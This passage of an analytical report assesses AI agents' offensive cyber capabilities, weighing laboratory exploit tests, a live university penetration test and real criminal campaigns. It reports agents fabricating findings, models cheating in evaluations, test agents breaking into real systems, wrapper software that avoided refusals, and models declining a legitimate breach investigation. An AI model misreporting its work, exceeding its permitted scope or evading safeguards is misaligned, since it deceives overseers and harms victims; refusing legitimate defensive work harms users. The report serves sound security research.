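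The later figures are also weak evidence about AI. An attacker who works from a released fix can't exploit the flaw before the fix is out, so a negative mean time to exploit must reflect many attacks that began earlier, mostly through zero-days. Suppose 40% of exploited flaws are zero-days, first attacked 30 days before the fix, and the rest are first attacked 20 days after it. The mean is then zero. If the share of zero-days rises to 54%, the mean falls to −7 days, although attackers are no faster with either kind of flaw.

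Data for 2026 fit an effect of AI somewhat better. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) lists 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Subtracting zero-days from the monthly average of exploited flaws shows that those that already had a fix rose from fewer than three a month to between six and seven. Agents that work from published fixes would produce this pattern, but so would a larger supply of flaws, and the number published each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

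Google's analysts call it only "possible" that attackers find AI useful for this work. They cite a flaw in remote-access software that one group of attackers exploited within four days of publication and five more groups within seven. An AI agent had found that flaw for defensive purposes, but this does not show how the attackers wrote their exploits. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company VulnCheck judged in July 2026 that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

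To credit AI with faster attacks, analysts would have to track already-fixed flaws separately from zero-days, account for the growing number of published flaws, and find traces of AI in the exploits or on the attackers' machines. Some direct evidence of AI use is emerging, such as the system for turning fixes into exploits that Google described in November 2026 (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*).

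Attackers also ignore nearly all published flaws. Google's analysts saw attacks on only 0.23% of those published in 2026. CVE-GENIE reproduced about half of the flaws it tried for a few dollars each, so the difficulty of triggering a flaw cannot be the only reason attackers leave so many alone. Many flaws affect software few people use or give an attacker nothing valuable.

### From a prepared machine to many different ones

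In all these experiments, the agent worked on a machine with exactly the right version of the software and could try again after every failure. Small differences can matter even under these conditions. One CVE-GENIE run failed because the agent had changed a system setting, and a fresh attempt succeeded. Real targets run different versions with different settings and protective software. A failed attempt may crash the target, which alerts its owner and ends the attack.

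The Anthropic exploits also covered only parts of an attack. The Firefox test ran only the component that executes code from web pages, and attackers usually have to combine a flaw in it with others. The Windows flaws were useful only to someone who already had access to the machine. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

These obstacles greatly reduce the number of victims. If an attacker can reach 20% of the 9,330 organisations exposed on day 1 of the patching curve over the internet, half of those have a configuration that suits the exploit, and the exploit works on 80% of that half, there will be about 746 victims. If attacks begin on day 15, the same percentages leave 283. Starting on day 1 still produces 2.6 times as many victims, provided that the attacker can get to all of them quickly.

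An attacker pays only once for an exploit that works on many machines. Each Windows exploit cost $2,000, so using one against 746 victims would cost less than $3 per victim. By Carlini and colleagues' reasoning, an up-front cost of $2,000 still protects software with few users. CVE-GENIE's cost of a few dollars per flaw would remove that protection, but only where triggering the flaw alone gives an attacker something of value.

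## What do the tests assume, and what happens when the assumptions are relaxed?

The exploit experiments made the task easier by giving agents a prepared machine and a fresh start after every failure. Tests of longer intrusions are also easier than real attacks because the tester usually puts the agent inside the network, nobody defends the network, and the model's safeguards are off. Other test conditions make the task harder for agents, especially token limits and basic agent software.

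| Test condition | Likely effect on measured ability |
|---|---|
| The agent starts with initial access | Overstates it, unless the attacker gets access some other way |
| Nobody defends the network | Overstates it |
| Alarms have no consequences | Overstates it |
| The tester knows that a solution exists | Overstates it for unknown flaws, but not for published ones |
| The token budget is large | Overstates it only if the target is worth less than the tokens |
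| The token budget is small | Understates it |
| The agent software is simple | Understates it |
| Developer safeguards are off | Overstates it for users of closed models, but hardly for users of open-weight ones |

### Starting inside the network

AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has already got in. According to *AgentCyberRange*, many public tests also leave out the steps of finding exposed services and gaining a first foothold.

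If an agent could get in 20% of the time and completed 30% of intrusions once inside, it would complete only 6% from the outside. But an attacker doesn't have to use the same agent for both parts. The attacker can get access through phishing or buy it. Poddar reported a price of $439 in 2026.

Suppose an attacker pays that price and then runs an agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts, at the $85 per attempt that AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6. If the attacker can keep trying with the same access, a completed attack costs about $722 on average. If the target detects every failure, the attacker has to buy new access each time, and the average cost rises to about $1,750. The first stage, which is missing from the tests, therefore adds a few hundred dollars to the cost of an attack, and considerably more if the target detects failed attempts.

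At least one test has included the first stage of an attack, initial access. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model carried out a whole attack on "a real network". Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, uses the result to argue for faster investment in AI offence and defence. A network of real machines could still have been built for a test, so the result is better evidence about getting in than about getting past defenders.

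### Professionals and agents on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used networks that people depended on every day. With a large university's agreement, they had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in its computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Seven of the networks' 12 sections were open to the internet, and the other five required a connection to the university's private network. Everyone received an account with a student's permissions. The professionals earned $2,000 each for up to ten hours of work.

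The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. One model supervises the work and assigns tasks to other models, up to eight of which were active at once. A separate component checks each finding before the agent reports it. One version ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

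Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and severity. The table shows six of the 15 participants the researchers ranked. The numbers of valid findings are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rank | Participant | Score | Findings reported | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 111.4 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 95.2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | Professional | 90.0 | 8 | 8 |
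| 4 | Professional | 85.8 | 13 | 13 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 53.2 | 11 | 6 |
| 13 | Professional | 25.4 | 3 | 3 |

ARTEMIS's second place is impressive, but its exact rank depends on the scoring. Two professionals had more valid findings, and ARTEMIS beat the third-place professional by only five points. However, the winner may have had an advantage, having studied the university's public systems before the exercise began. The test included only ten people and one run of each ARTEMIS version, so a repeat could easily produce a different order.

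Seven of the 22 findings from ARTEMIS's two versions were false, compared with two of the 71 that the professionals reported. In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password and reported a successful login, although the site had sent it back to the login page. False reports waste a client's time in an authorised test, and a criminal who believed one would also waste time and might attract attention.

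The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. But the $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The mixed version, which came second, cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Over ten hours, this works out at about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the mixed version and $87 for the average professional at $60 an hour.

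Those costs don't include supervision. A researcher watched every agent session live and could stop it at any time, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. Both were there to prevent damage, and no agent went outside the permitted area.

The IT staff also made the network easier to attack, because they knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The university kept its software patched and its firewalls running, but nobody was trying to stop the agents.

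Finding flaws is also only part of an intrusion. The best professionals tended to use one flaw to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. It lost points this way when it reported minor flaws in a remote-control system and missed a serious one that eight of the ten professionals found. The serious flaw required working through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. Its reliance on text commands helped elsewhere, when both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose web page would not open in the professionals' browsers.

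### Alarms and defenders

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. By late October, its blog listed no post announcing results from such a range. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest range the institute had built. A range can be hard because the attack is long or the flaws are obscure, so beating one does not by itself show that a model can get past people who are watching for it.

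A small change to the earlier retry calculation shows how much alarms could matter. That calculation let an agent fail at a step and try again without risk. Suppose instead that each failed try has a chance d of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. If a try works with probability p, and the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or the defenders stop it, its chance of getting through one step is

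p / [p + (1 − p)d].

Raising this to the power of 32 gives the chance of completing a 32-step intrusion.

| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Completed if 80% of tries work | Completed if 95% of tries work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 45% | 85% |
| 25% | 14% | 66% |
| 50% | 2% | 44% |
| 100% | 0.08% | 19% |

On an undefended network, both agents finish every time if they have enough tokens. On a defended network where each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack, the less reliable agent completes fewer than half of its attempts. Extra tokens help less there because they also lead to more failures, while improvements in reliability help more.

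The calculation ignores alarms from steps that succeed, which favours the attacker, but it also assumes that somebody responds to every alarm in time, which favours the defender. Many organisations respond more slowly. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before the victim found out, so an undefended range may be a fair model of some real networks.

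Direct measurements are scarce. Irregular's tests of how well GPT-6 Astra evades detection come closest for a recent model. Standoff, an October 2026 exercise in Russia, did have live defenders. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, human hackers attacked with AI assistants while the defenders spent eight hours trying to work out who was behind the attacks and how dangerous the new opponent was. Because people and AI attacked together, the exercise cannot show what an agent would achieve alone.

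*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested AI agents that defended a small company network during 18 trials of an attack modelled on the ransomware group DarkSide. The agents contained the attack in 13 trials. In four others, the software rejected the defending agent's report because its format was wrong, and in the last one the agent decided not to act. With so few trials, the true containment rate could be from about 49% to 88%. The experiment measured how well the defence worked against one kind of attack, so it gives no success rate for AI attackers in general. But even a 49% containment rate would stop many intrusions that succeed on an undefended range.

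### Knowing that there is a way in

Earlier tests relied on staged challenges or on flaws that developers had already fixed, as Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports. The people who set such tests know that a solution exists, so an agent that keeps failing is right to continue. On a real network there may be no way in, or none that the agent could find, and every further attempt costs money.

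Lin and colleagues measured how much it helps to know what to look for. They chose four flaws that professionals had found and the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the agent hints at five levels of detail. It had one try of up to two hours for each flaw at each level. With the most detailed hints, it found three of the four flaws. At the two vaguest levels, it found the intended flaw in one of eight tries, although it often reported something less serious on the same machine.

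The team concluded that the agent had more trouble recognising flaws than using them. Twenty tries are too few to measure the effect of each level of hint, and the results were erratic. The agent found one flaw when the researchers named only the machine, but missed it when they gave the most detailed hint. Still, the overall pattern suggests that tests that reveal a flaw's type or location leave out much of the difficulty.

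Agents can also find flaws that nobody planted. In a two-week exercise, engineers at AISI used several leading models to search a staging copy of their own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. They found several real flaws, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The engineers ran the system and wanted to fix it, so they were in a much easier position than an outsider.

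The assumption is realistic for published flaws. An attacker who starts from a security fix knows that there was a flaw and roughly where it was. The models in Anthropic's experiment with Firefox and Windows had the same information.

AISI found cheating in its cyber evaluations, which also makes the scores harder to interpret. The Decoder reports that five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs.

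### Token budgets and agent software

The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. Five times the budget made the horizon 3.4 times as long. In AISI's tests, 20 times the budget raised the horizon from about 2 to 14 hours. The two groups used different models and tasks, but in both cases testing with the lower budget missed most of what the model could do.

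A test with an unlimited token budget would overstate what criminals can afford to do to ordinary people, even if it correctly measured what the model can do. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on work that would take a person one minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. At the Claude Opus 4.6 price of $85 per 100 million tokens, each billion costs $850. Criminals might spend that several times over to attack a large company, but not to attack most households.

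Results also depend on the software around the model. In the university experiment, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 19.4 in a simpler research agent. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and the research agent after just under two hours. ARTEMIS worked for the full 16 hours by splitting the work into sessions and summarising its progress at the end of each.

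ARTEMIS's advantage over the simpler agent almost disappeared on short puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of a standard set of capture-the-flag tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the simpler agent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Better software seems to help a model plan and keep going, and short puzzles hardly test those abilities. AISI acknowledges that using simple agent software lowers its time-horizon results.

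### Safeguards and access to models

Testers often remove the protections that apply to ordinary users so they can measure what a model can do. For one evaluation in July 2026, AISI had the developers' cyber filters switched off and gave the models access to the open internet. It notes that the public does not get the models in this form. Anthropic also turned off its safeguards for the experiment with security fixes.

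Safeguards on closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, block many requests. The company Scale AI sent 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse to a range of models. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that every leading closed model gave a forbidden answer less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time. The leading open-weight model gave one 44% of the time.

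These rates do not translate directly into success rates for attacks. A long intrusion involves many requests, so one refusal at a critical step could stop it, but many of the steps look like ordinary computer administration, so a model may not refuse them. Refusals also vary with the agent software. Two existing agents refused the university task outright, while ARTEMIS ran the same models without any refusals.

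Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate a breach after American models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The assumption that safeguards are off is close to accurate for open-weight models. AISI explains that users can remove the safeguards, and that the developer can neither monitor those users nor withdraw the model. GLM-5.2 had few safeguards to begin with. The non-profit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

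### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker who wants to avoid safeguards altogether has to use a weaker model. In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model to a closed model that performed similarly and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

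The estimate for short tasks is more reliable because it draws on many more tests. But ranges resemble intrusions more closely, and the longer lag there is consistent with long attacks being generally hard to sustain. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular skill or because it lost track of what it was doing. The institute also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

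Other groups' results are similar. Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, gives an estimate of six to seven months, dated 16 October 2026. Epoch AI rates Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on its index of cyber ability. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean the gap has widened since July.

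A lag in months implies a difference in ability. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leading model can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. The difference may be larger for now, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose well above that trend in April. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

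Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a range attempt with 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. But the DeepSeek model didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated attempts help little if they all stall at the same step.

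The open-weight models are already good enough for some attacks. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, which used different fixes and a different test, the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 produced only two working Firefox exploits.

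## What has happened outside the laboratory?

In every test described so far, the attackers had permission. Criminals and spies don't publish their results, so evidence about how they use AI comes mostly from the companies that catch them. At the start of 2026, much of that evidence concerned a single campaign. By November, investigators had described several more, including one in which they could count both failed and successful attempts.

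### A spying campaign in 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

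Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the operational work, from the first reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions, such as when to go from looking for weaknesses to using them and which data to take. The estimate doesn't mean that the campaign would have gone almost as well without people.

Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also fabricated some results, such as passwords that did not work and public information presented as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its output, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Lin and colleagues' agent had the same weakness.

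As the model's developer, Anthropic could see what the attackers asked for and how the agent responded, but it had a less direct view of the victims' networks. It did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would have helped other companies look for the same intruders, so outsiders could check little of its account.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published three months later, judged that autonomous attacks were still limited. AI was doing more parts of an attack, but people still stepped in at the critical points. Laboratory results at the time were consistent with this, since no model had yet completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step range.

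### Google's findings in May and September 2026

In May 2026, Google described what it believed was the first zero-day exploit criminals developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several well-known criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular program for managing computers over the web. An attacker still needed a valid password, so the exploit would have been most useful to criminals with a stock of stolen ones. Google warned the program's makers and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

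Google's analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. They based this on the exploit's code, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but much weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. The analysts also pointed out that the flaw was a logic error, a kind of mistake that language models are good at noticing and conventional scanning software often misses. That makes it more plausible that a model found it.

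The same publication describes a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. Google's analysts think the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI. Most attackers, though, used language models much as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

The case that drew most attention in Google's September report was a theft of credentials, which are passwords and the keys that programs use to identify themselves. Criminals broke into one organisation's cloud computing account and used it as a base. With an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions, they then took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of credentials from other organisations. AI agents managed the search for weak systems and dealt with errors.

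News accounts differ on when the six hours began. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* includes the break-in at the first organisation in one sentence and leaves it out in another. Either way, the six hours include both building and using the system, which is unusual among published timings. They do not include turning the credentials into money, and the accounts do not report how many of the credentials were useful to the thieves.

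CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers thought the campaign mattered because of how quickly and independently the agents had combined existing techniques. The researchers had not yet seen anyone use a system that both found zero-days and exploited them against real targets without human help. One espionage group linked to China had tried to build an agent that could explore a target by itself, but had not succeeded.

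### One hacker and 1,200 websites

The most informative case became public on 19 October 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had been searching the internet for copies of an open-source AI platform that users had accidentally left exposed. From about 2 October, he found about two dozen that people were using maliciously, and he could watch them work. The most prolific user was a Chinese-speaking hacker who, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies while doing almost none of the work.

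Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, reports that the hacker launched the agents on 25 September against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were shorter than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. The campaign appeared to use both DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. Fagerland estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful intrusion.

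Those totals imply that about 8% of the attempts had succeeded, at an average cost of about $4 per site attacked, and that roughly five companies were breached each day. Some of the other attempts may still have been under way when Reuters published the story, so the final success rate could be higher.

Reuters identified the victims through its own review of the hacker's activity and asked them for comment. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said that the hacker had reached a separate site that held only product support information, and that it had contained the threat. The engine manufacturer Cummins said it was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses acknowledged that the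 hacker had got in, and the other victims on the list did not reply.

Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The statements from SharkNinja and Cummins suggest that some of these intrusions reached only the edge of a company's systems, such as a supplier's website, and did not give the hacker control of the company's internal network. However, companies have good reason to play down a breach.

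The total of more than 100 companies also depends heavily on the records of the hacker's own system, some of which are the agents' own reports. If these agents reported falsely as often as Lin and colleagues' agent did (7 in 22), the real number would be closer to 68 and the cost per company about $73. The campaign would still be large and cheap. Reuters' inquiries confirmed several breaches, so the agents' reports were not all false.

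### How the campaign compares with the tests

The hacker's agents had to gain access on their own, unlike the agents in AISI's ranges. The campaign therefore provides evidence about the first stage of an attack, but little about later stages, because nobody has published how far the agents got once they were inside.

There was also no guarantee that the agents could get into any of the 1,200 sites. Fagerland was impressed by how they responded. After finding no weakness in one large company's main application, they looked for other systems connected with the company and spent hours working on one of them. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he said, using slang for unskilled attackers who rely on other people's programs.

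The defenders seem to have been slow. At a typical breached site, agents kept trying for about 23 hours, and nobody stopped them in time. The undefended range was apparently a fair model of those sites. The failures are harder to interpret, since an agent may have been blocked, faced a site with no flaw it could find, or given up too early.

The $50 cost per breached company is about a ninth of the $439 that Poddar reported for access bought from other criminals, though a buyer would probably pay much less than $439 for access to a product support site. The hacker needs to make an average of only $50 from each breached company to cover the tokens, but there is no evidence that the campaign made even that much. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, that agents of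 this kind fundamentally change "the economics of exploitation". The campaign supports his claim about costs but does not yet show how much an attacker can earn.

Some of the other attackers had clearer ways to make money. Of those Fagerland watched, one stole a large collection of credit card data and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. In August, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used an AI coding tool to break into seven organisations. In September, it described a series of attacks by AI agents on 25 companies, in which the thieves took at least 600,000 card records.

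In October, attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users of the coding platform OpenCode and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases, Forlini reports. The company's founder said an autonomous model had been attacking its systems for 48 hours without a break.

### Attacks built from software updates

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that it had found attackers using AI to discover and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Its analysts had found an exposed server hosting a system of several agents. The system watched for updates to popular web applications, worked out from the changes which flaw each update fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit. Anthropic's experiment with Firefox and Windows had tested much the same idea under controlled conditions.

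The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than an experiment. Judging by that data, the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the files were in Russian. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one comment called the system a "pilot", so the operator may still have been trying it out. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Without that number, nobody can calculate its success rate or compare it with the hacker's 8%.

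Some news reports described the operation more broadly than the quotation above, which covers only finding and exploiting a flaw. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. The server also held programs for exploring a victim's network and guessing passwords, but their presence does not show whether an agent or a person ran them.

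The change since September may also be smaller than it looks. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google said in September it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets, but had seen them by November. CyberInsider interprets the September statement more narrowly, to mean that Google had not seen systems that find and exploit zero-days. The system on the server worked from published fixes, which is easier than finding zero-days. Google's analysts think attackers may also find it more efficient, because an update gives a model only a limited amount of code to examine.

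In another case from the autumn, AI may have increased an attack's reach without shortening the time to exploit. In late August, attackers were already using two flaws in print management software before anyone had published them. Security researchers then used language models to write working exploits within a day of publication. A second campaign began four days after publication and hit hundreds of organisations. The security company GreyNoise believes that its exploits came from language models. Riley reports that in one of those organisations, the intruders had administrator control of the whole network within minutes.

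Other attackers use ready-made agent systems that security professionals developed for authorised testing. The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about one of these systems, which attackers had been using since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Google saw two more in use, one during an intrusion in the American aerospace industry.

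### The faults Google saw

Google's analysts found that these systems "trade stealth for velocity". They leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code, so defenders who look for them have a good chance of noticing. This fits the earlier calculation, in which each failed attempt might set off an alarm. An agent that makes hundreds of careless attempts can do well against a small shop whose systems nobody monitors, but badly against a bank.

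Many AI-written exploits also fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. An agent able to test its exploits can easily discard the ones that fail. Defenders have a harder task because they must work out which of the several hundred published programs pose a real threat.

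Google expects the systems to become stealthier and to need less human involvement as the models improve. The models' recent progress in tests makes this forecast reasonable. But John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says most attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

### Less skill and stolen computing

A criminal case supports RAND researchers' view that unskilled people can now carry out attacks with an agent's help. Analysts at the research company OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server and found that one attacker had breached 14 companies with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The attacker often gave only vague instructions and left the agent to work out the rest. The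 two products' safeguards did not prevent the breaches.

Not all attackers who use AI are as unskilled as this one. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, studied how attackers use AI and found that their sophistication varied widely. Some used it to write advanced malicious programs, others to run larger criminal operations, and many to look for flaws they could report for a reward.

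Hughes and colleagues found that members of criminal forums hardly discussed such agents. This seems to conflict with the cases here, but they stopped collecting data in July 2026, before most of the criminal campaigns described here came to light.

Some attackers make other people pay for their computing, although estimates of an attack's cost usually assume that the attacker pays the normal price. Google found criminals stealing access to AI services and running models in companies' cloud accounts. Matthews reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million. At the hacker's rate of $50 per breach, $100,000 would pay for 2,000 breaches. However, many criminals buy their stolen access from the thieves. The average price of this access on underground markets more than doubled in 2026, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google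 warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*.

### Who gets caught

Several of the best-documented cases came to light because an attacker was careless.

| Case | How it came to light | What investigators could count |
|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's records of its own model's use | About 30 targets, a handful of them breached |
| Credential theft in six hours, 2026 | Google's investigation of an intrusion | Thousands of stolen credentials |
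| Attacks on online shops, 2026 | The hacker's exposed AI platform | More than 1,200 sites attacked, more than 100 companies breached |
| Attacks by a low-skilled hacker | Agent sessions on a compromised server | 14 companies breached |
| Attacks built from updates, 2026 | An exposed server | No published number of victims |

Such evidence leaves out attackers who protect their servers. They may well be more skilled than the ones investigators found, in which case the known cases would understate what the best attackers can do with AI. Investigators also recognise AI use from traces left in the code, such as the invented severity score in the May 2026 exploit. A criminal can remove much of that evidence by deleting the program's comments.

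Failures mostly go unreported. If agents attack 1,000 companies and breach 20, only those 20 have a reason to call in investigators, who therefore see only the successful attacks. A hacker whose agents achieve nothing in a week may give up, and nobody writes a report about it. The campaign against online shops is valuable because the exposed platform recorded attempts as well as successes. But Fagerland described the most prolific of about two dozen operators, so multiplying that hacker's 100 companies by 24 would greatly overestimate what the whole group did.

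The organisations that publish these cases also have something to gain. NorForge, Gambit and Google's Mandiant sell security services, so they benefit from alarming discoveries. Anthropic's incentives are more mixed, since its report publicised both the power of its model and a failure to prevent misuse. Reuters' own review of the hacker's activity is therefore valuable, as are the confirmations from victims, who gain nothing by admitting a breach.

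Two incidents from July 2026 should be considered separately from the criminal cases. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and an agent running on an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by AISI. Both incidents are evidence that agents can act against real systems, but they can't be used to estimate how many criminals use agents or how often those criminals succeed.

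### Two mistaken alarms

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, but the program was a research prototype. Researchers at New York University had built it for a study and, while testing it, uploaded it to a public website that checks suspicious files, where ESET found it. At the time, ESET had seen no attacks using the program and thought it might be unfinished.

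ESET correctly described what the program could do and was wrong only about where it came from. A malicious program is evidence that someone wrote it, but showing that a crime took place requires other evidence. For the system that Google found in November 2026, that evidence was the victims' data on the same server. The May 2026 exploit is less certain, because Google may have stopped the criminals before they used it.

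The second mistake was a claim that AI was behind about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks. It appeared in a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without giving evidence. MIT withdrew the paper that autumn.

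No reliable figure has replaced it, and any new one would depend heavily on what counts as using AI. The term could cover both a gang that asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note and one whose AI agents break into 100 companies. Hultquist told ITPro that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", which may well be true but doesn't distinguish between these uses. A more useful survey would record which steps the AI carried out in each attack and how often people had to step in.

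## How much faster and wider do attacks become?

The evidence that AI lets attackers hit more targets is stronger than the evidence that it speeds up each attack. One person's agents have attacked many targets at once, although a single break-in still took most of a day. In laboratory tests, models have written exploits within hours of being given a software fix, but investigators can't yet tell how much AI has contributed to the fall in the time attackers take to exploit flaws.

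### Time per intrusion

Agents carry out known steps quickly but are slow when they have to search. In the Canadian experiment, the agents that succeeded with an expert's plan took about half an hour at most, but the best of them failed without one after more than three hours. Outside the laboratory, a successful break-in at an online shop took about 23 hours. There is no figure for how long a skilled person would have needed at the same shops, so it is unclear whether the agents were faster.

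If AI speeds up only part of an intrusion, the rest limits the gain. When a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose an intrusion takes a person 100 hours, and software does 80 of those hours' work 100 times faster. The 80 hours shrink to 48 minutes, but the other 20 remain. The intrusion now takes 20.8 hours, which is 4.8 times faster.

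| Share of the time that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

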